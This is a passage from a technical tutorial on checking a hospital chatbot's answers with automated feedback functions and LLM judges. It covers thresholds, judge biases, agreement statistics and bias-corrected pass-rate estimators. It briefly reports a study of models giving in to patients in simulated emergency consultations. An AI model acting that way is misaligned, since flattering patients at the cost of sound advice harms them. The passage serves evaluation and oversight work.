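The average score is 0.67. Databricks' *TruLens scorers* convert a score to "yes" or "no" using a default threshold of 0.5, so this answer would pass even though a patient who followed it would take twice the prescribed dose. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would catch this answer, but one more correct claim would raise the average to 0.75 and the answer would pass again. The hospital's criterion requires support for every statement, so its function should take the lowest score, which is 0.

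Taking the lowest score means that one wrongly rejected claim can fail the whole answer. If the function wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent, an answer with ten supported claims has a 26% chance of failing (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Long answers will therefore fail more often than short ones, even when they are as accurate.

Developers can check which errors a function misses before they take up more of clinicians' time. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages good responses in five ways: it cuts off the end, shuffles the sentences, changes numbers, removes names or repeats sentences. The hospital can take answers that clinicians passed, change a dose in each, and check whether the function fails the altered answers. Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement.

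### What a judge has to see

Kumar and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same 1,100 claims, once with the source document and once without. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims the judge flagged and the share of good claims it didn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the source their scores differed by at most 0.022.

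A better model doesn't help much when the judge can't see the retrieved passages. In one example, an assistant told a user that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost of adding a second floor to a house, but one of them gave a price range. The answer looks careful, and a judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts.

Giving the judge more material can make it less accurate. On news summaries, its balanced accuracy was 0.769 when it was given the article and 0.618 when it was also given a correct summary written by a person. With the added summary, it rejected many more correct sentences, probably because the summary had left those facts out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. Answers about discharge notes are more like summaries because many different wordings are acceptable, so the hospital should give the judge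 the note without a reference answer.

How the source is presented also affects the judge's verdicts. When the researchers numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many errors. When they showed only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the full source but raised slightly more false alarms. A discharge note is short enough to show in full. Asking the judge to restate the source first made its verdicts worse.

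Most of these tests of form used one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the thresholds they had set. The benefit of the source itself is much better established, because it appeared with all three judges and the researchers checked the judges' verdicts against existing human labels.

### Three checks for retrieval systems

If the hospital also wanted to answer questions from thousands of patient leaflets, the assistant would have to search them first. Such systems, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can fail to find the right text or fail to use it properly. TruLens offers a separate check for each step:

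| Check | What it asks | An example that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context relevance | Does the retrieved text bear on the question? | The patient asks about ramipril, and the search returns a leaflet on inhalers |
| Groundedness | Does the retrieved text support the answer? | The leaflet gives no dose, and the answer says 5 mg |
| Answer relevance | Does the answer address the question? | The patient asks whether to stop amlodipine, and the answer explains what blood pressure is |

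The three results help developers find the fault. If context relevance is low, they should fix the search before they rewrite the prompt.

An answer can pass all three checks and still be wrong. The search may return an outdated leaflet, or it may return a passage on when to take ramipril and miss the pregnancy warning further down. Answer relevance is also a weaker standard than helpfulness. "Please follow the medication changes in your note" addresses the patient's question, but it doesn't tell them what to do.

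### Helpfulness: a judge with a written rubric

No rule can tell whether a patient could act on an answer, so the hospital uses an LLM judge. The judge needs a rubric, which is a written description of what passes and what fails. It might read:

> Read the patient's question, the discharge note and the answer. Decide whether the patient could act on the answer. Pass it if it tells the patient what to do about everything they asked, in words that someone without medical training would understand. If the note doesn't settle the question, pass an answer that says so and names someone to ask. Fail it if it only sends the patient back to the note, omits a medicine or time the patient needs, or contains an unexplained abbreviation. Ignore accuracy, length, formatting and tone. Quote the words that decided your verdict, give your reason, and then write "pass" or "fail".

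The rubric puts the reason before the verdict because a language model writes one word after another. If the verdict comes first, the model can only justify what it has already written. Wahi tested this with a judge that scored the quality of 54 code repositories, and compared its scores with reference scores, 39 of which a model had produced. With the original rubric, the judge matched the reference score exactly for 46.3% of the repositories, and four rewrites of the rubric did not improve on that. The last rewrite reached 42.6%, and moving the reason before the score raised its agreement to 51.9%. That is five more repositories than before the move and three more than with the original rubric.

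Soumik (2026) provides better evidence in *Judging the Judges*, which compares five judges' verdicts with people's on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 65.2% but changed the other four judges' agreement by two percentage points or less. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but most judges will gain little from it.

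The hospital could ask for a score instead of a pass/fail verdict. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, people and LLM judges agreed most closely on a 0-to-5 scale, but only by a small margin. The intraclass correlation was 0.853, against 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study compared ranges of numbers and offers little evidence on whether coarse scales work better than fine ones. It didn't test pass/fail grading. The best range also depended on the task, and for chatbot answers it was 0 to 10.

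A judge may not be able to use a fine scale. Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue (2026), in *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, cite an earlier benchmark that asked GPT-4 for scores from 1 to 10. GPT-4's scores distinguished only three levels of quality when compared with human scores. Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue therefore used scores of 0, 1 and 2 to compare three systems on 32 questions. The judge and the one human rater chose the same best system but ranked the other two differently. Fewer levels make scores easier to interpret, but the judge can still disagree with people.

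### Harmlessness: a rule and a low threshold

The hospital's harmlessness function combines a rule with a classifier, and an answer fails if either flags it. The rule flags any medicine named in the answer but not in the note. It needs a list of brand names, or it will flag Norvasc when the note uses the name amlodipine. The rule catches "take ibuprofen for any headaches" but misses "skip a tablet if you feel dizzy" because it doesn't name a medicine. It also wrongly flags "Your note doesn't mention ibuprofen, so ask your pharmacist."

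The classifier covers advice that the rule misses. It takes each sentence of the answer, along with the note, as input and estimates the probability that the sentence gives advice the note doesn't contain. The highest probability becomes the answer's score.

The threshold for flagging should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. If the probability of harm is *p*, leaving the answer unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × (cost of a miss). Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

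*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2.

This calculation assumes that the probabilities are accurate, which is unlikely for a classifier trained on few examples. The hospital should therefore compare thresholds on trial answers that the classifier didn't train on. Suppose clinicians rated 100 of these and failed 10 for harmlessness:

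| Threshold | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 90 |
| 0.2 | 9 of 10 | 14 of 90 |

If each miss counts as four false alarms, the weighted error total is 19 at the higher threshold and 18 at the lower, so the two perform about equally. If each miss counts as ten, the totals are 43 and 24, and the lower threshold is clearly better. A hospital would probably consider a missed harm at least as serious as ten false alarms.

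The lower threshold flags 23 answers when only 10 are harmful, so the share of flagged answers is a poor estimate of how often the assistant gives harmful advice. Estimating rare harms takes more ratings than this sample contains.

### Improving a function with development ratings

The simplest way for developers to use the trial ratings is to choose a threshold, as above, because they have to set only one number. They can also put rated answers into the judge's prompt as examples. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a team that had 30 rated samples, used 20 as examples and tested the judge on the other 10. Agreement with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but ten samples are too few to show that the gain was real.

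A program can also search for a better prompt. In *SPEAR* (2026), an optimiser repeatedly rewrites a judge's prompt to increase the judge's agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa. A classifier takes the most data to train because it has to learn the criterion from the labels alone. It would learn very little from ten harmful answers, so the hospital would have to write more examples or search the trial run for them.

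All of these methods can fit the function to chance features of the sample. Suppose developers try 20 prompts, each of which would agree with clinicians on 80% of all answers. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will, by luck, agree on an average of about 92% of a sample of 30 rated answers. With 300 rated answers, the figure would be about 84%. Real prompts tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but an automatic search may try hundreds of prompts, which increases it.

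Wahi's team tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code repositories until its scores exactly matched the human scores on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched the reference scores on 51.9%. Some of the drop may come from the reference scores, since people scored only 15 of the repositories and a model scored the rest.

A larger sample doesn't always prevent the problem. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 540 texts for faithfulness to their input data and adjusted the prompt for their judge, DeepSeek, by hand to match the labels. On 108 held-out texts, DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350. With the same prompt, Kimi's kappa barely changed, from 0.712 to 0.711. The researchers had fitted the prompt to DeepSeek's mistakes, which may explain why only DeepSeek got worse.

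The hospital can split its trial answers into two parts, one for writing and adjusting prompts and one for choosing between the finished candidates. It still needs the 200 held-out answers to test the chosen candidate, because the choice favours candidates that scored well by chance.

### Biases of LLM judges and their remedies

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still favour some for reasons that people would reject. Length is the best-known example. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare pairs of news summaries. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When they forced all summaries to a fixed share of the article's length, the longer one won 57%. They had no human verdicts, so some of the longer summaries may have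 deserved to win.

Soumik removed that doubt by expanding answers to nearly three times their length without adding any facts. His bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. It ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that judges penalised obvious padding, but many rewarded authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, but it used a single prompt and benchmark. The bias seems to be shrinking, but it varies with the judge and with what makes the answer longer.

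Teams can measure a judge's length bias on their own ratings by subtracting the human score from the judge's score for each answer, then fitting a line that predicts this difference from the answer's length. A clear upward slope means the judge rewards length more than people do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated data with a built-in length bias. The judge's scores looked consistent and agreed well with the human scores, and the bias was visible only in the slope.

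Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly favoured answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose that had the same content, and their bias scores ranged from +0.40 to +0.76. On a subset of 30 pairs, these judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform before judging, which a few lines of code can do.

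Position bias arises only when a judge compares two answers, so it does not affect the hospital's pass/fail functions, but it matters if the hospital asks a judge which of two versions is better. Zarei and colleagues found that swapping two summaries of equal length reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04, but he used identical answers and allowed ties, whereas Zarei and colleagues made the judges choose one.

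Judges can also favour their own outputs, even with pass/fail criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check exactly, such as "no commas". Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output when it was their own. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points compared with a panel of judges. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy, so the hospital should be especially careful with a judge's verdicts on advice such as "call your doctor".

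Judges can also be biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that two other models had scored as about equal. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both. Eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Using a judge from a different family than the assistant's model is a sensible precaution, but the hospital still has to compare the judge's verdicts with the clinicians'.

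Researchers have tested several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Allow "equal" and assess each criterion before the verdict (Zarei and colleagues) | 44% to 65% less disagreement between the two orders |
| Judge both orders and call any disagreement a tie (Soumik) | Slightly better on ordinary pairs, but up to 11 points worse on pairs with a deceptively attractive wrong answer |
| Combine both orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning (Soumik) | 4.5 to 11.5 points more agreement with people on ordinary pairs for three of five judges, little change for the other two |
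| Correct statistically for empty elaboration (*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*) | Better rankings from biased judges, little effect on neutral ones |
| Take a majority vote of five judges from different families (Pombal and colleagues) | Less self-preference, but some remained |
| Choose a winner on each of five qualities, then take the majority (Yang and colleagues) | 31.5% less self-preference on average |

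Judging both orders can do harm because it turns some correct verdicts into ties. This happens when a judge picks the better answer in one order and the more attractive but worse answer in the other. Less disagreement between orders also doesn't prove that a judge is more often right, since a judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent.

### Why the three scores stay separate

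The hospital now has three results for every answer and might be tempted to average them. Suppose a new version of the assistant changes the pass rates like this:

| | Helpful | Accurate | Harmless | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 80% | 90% | 98% | 89.3% |
| New version | 92% | 90% | 92% | 91.3% |

The average rises by two points, but four times as many answers now give advice that could harm a patient. An average lets a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another, but clear wording doesn't make up for advice to take ibuprofen with ramipril. Weighting the criteria would only change how large a gain is needed to offset a given loss.

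The three functions also make different kinds of mistakes. The harmlessness function flags too many answers by design, and the accuracy function is stricter on long answers. Averaging their scores would mix these errors, so the hospital could no longer correct each function's errors with clinicians' ratings for that criterion.

For an overall verdict, the hospital uses the rule it gave the clinicians: an answer passes only if it passes all three criteria. The program has to apply this rule to each answer, because the hospital can't tell from the three pass rates whether the same answers failed more than one criterion. The functions' errors also add up. If each function wrongly fails 5% of good answers, independently of the others, the overall verdict wrongly fails about 14% of them.

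## Checking a feedback function against human ratings

The hospital's developers will make no more changes to the accuracy function's prompt, model or threshold. They run the function on the 200 held-out answers and compare its verdicts with the clinicians'. The clinicians passed 140 answers because the note supported every statement, and failed the other 60. The function passed 133 of those 140, but also 24 of the 60 that the clinicians had failed.

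| | Function passes | Function fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians pass | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| Clinicians fail | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 157 | 43 | 200 |

### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Sensitivity is the share of answers that clinicians pass which the function also passes: 133/140, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of answers that clinicians fail which the function also fails: 36/60, or 0.60. The function rarely rejects a good answer, but it misses four in ten of the bad ones. (Some papers count a failure as the "positive" result, which swaps the two names.)

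Youden's J combines the two rates:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55

A function that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0. A coin toss also has a J of 0, and a perfect function has a J of 1. Balanced accuracy, which Kumar and colleagues used to compare judges with and without the source document, is J rescaled as (J + 1) / 2, or 0.775 here.

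### How agreement hides bias

The function and the clinicians agree on 169 of the 200 answers, or 84.5%. Cohen's kappa is 0.60, and the correlation between the two sets of verdicts is 0.61. Two clinicians who rated the same answers agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. By these figures, the function agrees with the clinicians about as well as another clinician does.

But the function passes 157 answers, or 78.5%, while the clinicians pass 70%. If the hospital reported the function's pass rate, the assistant would look 8.5 points more accurate than the clinicians judged it to be.

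The agreement rate depends only on how many verdicts differ, but the error in the pass rate also depends on the direction of the differences. The two clinicians' disagreements split evenly, so their pass rates were equal. The function disagreed with the clinicians on 31 of the 200 answers and was too lenient on 24 and too strict on 7. The 17 extra passes made its pass rate 8.5 percentage points too high. If it had been too lenient on all 31, agreement would still be 84.5%, but the pass rate would be 15.5 points too high. Kappa would be only slightly lower in that case, at about 0.57, compared with 0.63 if the disagreements had split almost evenly.

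The hospital can't simply subtract 8.5 points from every future result either, because the size of the error depends on how good the assistant is. If the clinicians would pass a share *p* of the answers, the function passes

sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

For this function that is 0.95*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*), or 0.40 + 0.55*p*.

| Clinicians' pass rate | Function's pass rate | Error |
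| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 67.5% | +17.5 points |
| 70% | 78.5% | +8.5 points |
| 90% | 89.5% | −0.5 points |

The function overestimates the pass rate most when the assistant is bad. It also understates changes, because J is the slope of this line, as *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out, and the function therefore multiplies every real difference in pass rate by J. If a new version of the assistant raised the clinicians' pass rate by 10 points, the function's would rise by only 5.5.

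### Choosing between functions

Raw agreement is an especially poor guide when failures are rare. The harmlessness classifier agrees with the clinicians on 93 of the 100 trial answers at the higher of its two thresholds and on 85 at the lower, but at the higher threshold it misses three more of the 10 harmful answers. The lower threshold has the better J, 0.74 compared with 0.57.

Collot and colleagues describe a similar case with two safety judges and 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 broke the rules. The first judge missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second missed 36 and raised 69. Accuracy and F1, a common measure that ignores correctly accepted responses, were higher for the second judge even though it missed more violations. J was higher for the first.

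They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each time looking for the judge that would rank five models most accurately. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the right judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for raw accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real judges are seldom that bad, so the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller in practice.

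J is also limited because it gives the two rates equal weight, which is wrong for a function whose misses do far more harm than its false alarms. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the whole confusion table as well. They reject kappa for choosing judges because it measures consistency between two raters rather than accuracy against the truth. But the clinicians' verdicts aren't the truth, so kappa is still useful for comparing the function with a second clinician.

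Both rates are estimates. With 60 failed answers, the 95% confidence interval for the function's specificity runs from about 0.47 to 0.71. With fewer failures, a team may learn almost nothing about specificity. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical answers, one judge correctly accepted 98% of the safe responses. But it had scored only one response that clinicians considered unsafe, too few to estimate how many unsafe responses it would miss.

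### Lenient judges and strict judges

Other judges are lenient in the same way as the hospital's function. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high school students. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which puts J below 0.25. This leniency made the models that wrote the feedback look better than they were. Letting a minority of judges veto a piece of feedback worked better than a majority vote, but it could not make up for how little of the invalid feedback each judge caught.

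The main judge in the medical study had the opposite fault of flagging too many responses. Out of 120 responses, it caught every one that most of the clinicians considered unsafe, but it called 44% unsafe, compared with the clinicians' 6.7%. The researchers then chose 72 more responses that were likely to include unsafe ones, without looking at the judge's verdicts. The judge caught all six unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 45% of the safe ones. A hospital could use such a judge to decide which responses a clinician should read, but not to estimate how many are unsafe.

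How lenient a judge looks also depends on whose ratings it is compared with. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently rated 50 answers. GPT-5.5 passed 17 answers that the stricter clinician failed, but the evidence of leniency was weaker when it was compared with the other clinician. Requiring all four judges to pass an answer roughly halved the wrong passes. One of the four, Grok, did about as well alone, so using a panel doesn't remove the need to check each judge.

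### Results for each criterion and type of output

An average over several criteria can hide one that the function cannot judge. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models in simulated emergency consultations gave in to patients. Two clinicians and a panel of three LLM judges sorted 95 conversations. They agreed closely on whether the model had given in (kappa about 0.95). But one clinician put 5 conversations in a category called "avoidance" and the other put 10, while the panel put none there. A hospital that used this panel to count evasive answers would have found none.

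Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites ratings of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and LLM judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately.

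An LLM judge can also apply a criterion differently from people. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had models interpret remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. One model inferred from the exclamation "that's a lot" that the speaker was astonished. People rated this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't said so. The judge's coherence score didn't help identify such cases because it was perfect for 59 of 60 interpretations.

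The same function may also do better on some outputs than on others. Suppose the hospital splits its 200 answers by the subject of the question:

| | Medication | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 80 | 120 |
| Good answers the function passes | 48 of 50 | 85 of 90 |
| Bad answers the function fails | 12 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Clinicians' pass rate | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Function's pass rate | 82.5% | 75.8% |

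Nearly all the bias comes from medication questions, where the function misses 18 of 30 bad answers. On everything else, its pass rate is less than a percentage point too high. If patients started asking more about medication, the function would become more lenient overall without anyone changing it. The hospital should decide how to split the questions before it sees the results, because if it tries enough splits, some will show large differences by chance.

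A judge that does well on a public benchmark still needs these checks. *Reliability without Validity* ranked 21 judges twice, by their agreement with human preferences on one benchmark and with objectively correct answers on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on the first and 20th on the second.

### Tests of whether a judge can replace a person

A kappa of 0.60 may be excellent for a difficult criterion and poor for an easy one. Several researchers have therefore compared the judge with individual human raters, who don't agree perfectly with each other either.

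*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test in which at least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one person's ratings and checks, item by item, whether that person or the LLM judge is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts as a win for both. The judge beats the person if its share of wins, plus a margin, is significantly higher than the person's share. This comparison is repeated for every rater, with a correction for running several significance tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

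The margin is larger when human ratings cost more: 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. A judge can therefore replace experts even if it does noticeably worse than they do. A hospital that cared more about errors than costs could choose a smaller margin.

At least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, but results varied by criterion. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, all the models that could read images passed on criteria about colour but did poorly on those about shape. Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge may also pass because the human raters are poor, so a team should always report how well the raters agree.

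This test needs the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical. Clinicians on different shifts, for example, would probably rate different answers. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced a version without that requirement, the Alternative Annotator Test with Resampled Annotations (AltRA-Test). It needs at least three human ratings per item, but they can come from anyone in the pool of raters. It works like this:

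1. Draw a random sample of items, as many as in the original set. The same item can come up more than once.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human ratings at random.
3. Make a copy of these ratings and replace one of the three with the judge's rating.
4. Calculate agreement among the all-human ratings and among the mixed ratings, using Krippendorff's alpha.
5. Subtract the all-human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
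6. Repeat many times. Omar and colleagues used 300 rounds.
7. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the rounds.

The margin is 0.1 × (1 − the all-human alpha), so the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. This makes the test stricter where people agree closely. The margin is smaller for larger panels, because replacing one rating affects the result less.

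In simulations with known correct answers, the test accepted judges that were more accurate than the human raters 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. It accepted less accurate judges less than 5% of the time. One real dataset, of labelled photographs, also had correct answers. On that dataset, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

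Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could process every kind of data, which left 201 pairs of judge and dataset. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 pairs passed, or 35%. When they counted a pair as passing if any of up to five prompting techniques worked, 95 passed, or 47%. Some of the extra passes may be due to luck, since each judge had several attempts.

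Whether a judge passed the check depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every judge passed for sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed for a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed very closely with one another. Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 100 to pass.

A function can pass this test and still be biased, as the hospital's function shows. Suppose three clinicians each pass 70% of answers and agree with one another 84% of the time, and the function agrees with each of them 84.5% of the time. The clinicians' alpha is about 0.62, so the margin is about 0.04, and the mixed alpha can fall to 0.58 without failing the test. Replacing one clinician with the function would lower it only to about 0.60. With enough answers, the function would pass the test even though its pass rate is 8.5 points too high. Its leniency barely lowers agreement when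 it is one of three raters, but would distort the result if it rated 2,000 answers alone.

The test also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the human raters. When the raters hardly agree, even random verdicts can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also match the raters as a whole but not every group among them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed when the researchers pooled all raters, but only one still passed when they tested 13 demographic groups separately.

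Some LLM judges match experts' ratings more closely than other experts do. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels scored diagnoses, and a group of LLM judges and a second human panel each rescored some of them. The LLM judges' scores were closer to the original experts' scores on every dimension. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the second human panel rated only 30 cases, while the LLM judges rated 300.

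### Consistency is not agreement with people

Running a judge several times is much cheaper than collecting human ratings, so a team might use stable scores as a sign of quality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested whether they are one. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people also scored every response.

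| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

The more consistent judge was further from the human scores. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain this, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The judges were small and old, and the responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so better judges may come much closer to the human scores. But repeated runs would not show whether they did, because repetition only reveals random variation, not mistakes that a judge makes every time.

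*Reliability without Validity* found the same with newer models and pairs of answers. Of the judges it tested for consistency, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992 out of 1, but also had the strongest bias towards answers in a particular position.

Agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence too, since they may have learned the same habits. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three people's ratings of analyses of human rights cases with ratings by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The LLM judges agreed with each other more than the people did on how comprehensive an analysis was, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. Each LLM judge's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33. The study concludes that the LLM judges share a pattern that differs from human judgment. That may be right, but when people agree so little, their average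 is a poor standard, and no judge could match it closely. On the simpler task of labelling whether something occurred in the text, the LLM judges matched people 96% to 98% of the time.

A judge may agree with human ratings for the wrong reason. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple models that used only the surface form of texts. These models reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Some of a judge's agreement with people could arise in the same way, for example if it prefers neat formatting and the better answers also happen to be neater. The test with altered doses guards against this because it changes a fact but not the style.

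### What to do with the result

If the function makes mistakes of a recognisable kind, the developers can revise it. They could start with the 24 bad answers that it passed, many of which may involve the same misreading of doses. But those answers are held out for testing, and studying them would make them unsuitable for testing the revised function. The developers must therefore either pay for a new rated sample afterwards or look for similar errors in the development set instead.

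A biased function may still be good enough as a screen. Of the 43 answers that the hospital's function failed, clinicians also failed 36, so a clinician who reads only flagged answers will rarely waste time. Among the 2,000 answers without human ratings, the function should flag about 430, about 360 of them bad. About 240 more bad answers would pass unnoticed, so the hospital can't use the function to decide which answers are safe to leave unread. The overly strict judge in the medical study would suit that purpose better. Han and colleagues suggest a similar role for judges in choosing models. Their judge and the human raters agreed on the two worst of five models but not on the best one. One of the two worst often stopped mid-sentence, so this was not a difficult test.

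If the team wants a pass rate, it can keep the function and use the human ratings to correct the function's results. This requires a J clearly above zero. When J is zero, the function passes good and bad answers equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about the assistant. The hospital's function has a J of 0.55, with a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.68, which is high enough for the correction.

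Otherwise, the team should drop the function and rely on human ratings alone. It should do the same if the function can't detect the failures that matter most, however well it does on the rest. If the clinicians disagree about a criterion, the hospital should rewrite the criterion first, because replacing the function won't help.

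## Combining both kinds of feedback into one estimate

The hospital now runs its accuracy function on the 2,000 answers that no clinician has rated, and the function passes 1,600 of them, or 80%. The clinicians passed 70% of the 200 answers they rated. The function's figure is based on ten times as many answers, but the function is lenient. Clinicians are the right people to judge the answers, although a different sample of 200 could easily have given 67% or 73%. Several formulas combine the two figures into one estimate that is free of the function's leniency and, in the best case, more precise than the clinicians' figure.

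### Why the raw pass rate is biased

Let θ be the share of answers that clinicians would pass if they rated everything, and *p* the share that the function passes. A pass is either a good answer that the function recognised or a bad one that it missed, which gives the formula already used to predict the function's pass rate:

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias:

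*p* − θ = (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) − θ × (1 − sensitivity)

The first term is the share of all answers that are bad but pass, and the second is the share that are good but fail. The raw pass rate is correct only when the two are equal, which for the hospital's function is when θ is about 89%. Scoring more answers doesn't remove the error, because it only makes the estimate of *p* more precise.

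### Three corrections

Solving the first equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / J

For the hospital, this is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55, or 72.7%. The pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity are all estimates, and each adds to the variance (the square of the standard error):

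variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/N + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / J²

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, N is the number of unrated answers (2,000), and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of answers that clinicians passed (140) and failed (60). The three terms in the brackets are 0.00008, 0.00030 and 0.00018. Dividing their sum by J² (0.3025) gives 0.0018, so the standard error is 4.3 percentage points.

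Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It takes the function's pass rate on the unrated answers and subtracts the average gap between function and clinicians in the rated sample:

θ = *p* − (*r* − *h*)

Here *r* is the function's pass rate in the rated sample, 78.5%, and *h* is the clinicians', 70%. The estimate is 80 − 8.5, or 71.5%. Subtracting 8.5 points is valid because the hospital drew the 200 answers at random from the same log, so the gap between the function and the clinicians should be the same in the rated and unrated answers, apart from chance.

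The variance of this estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/N + D/n, where n = 200 is the number of rated answers and D is the variance of the gap across individual answers. The gap is +1 for the 24 bad answers that the function passed, −1 for the 7 good answers that it failed, and 0 for the other 169. D is therefore 31/200 − 0.085², or 0.148, and the standard error is 2.9 percentage points.

The third method, PPI++, adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the function's scores count:

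θ = *h* + λ × (*p* − *r*)

With λ = 0, this is the clinicians' pass rate, and with λ = 1, it is ordinary PPI. The variance is

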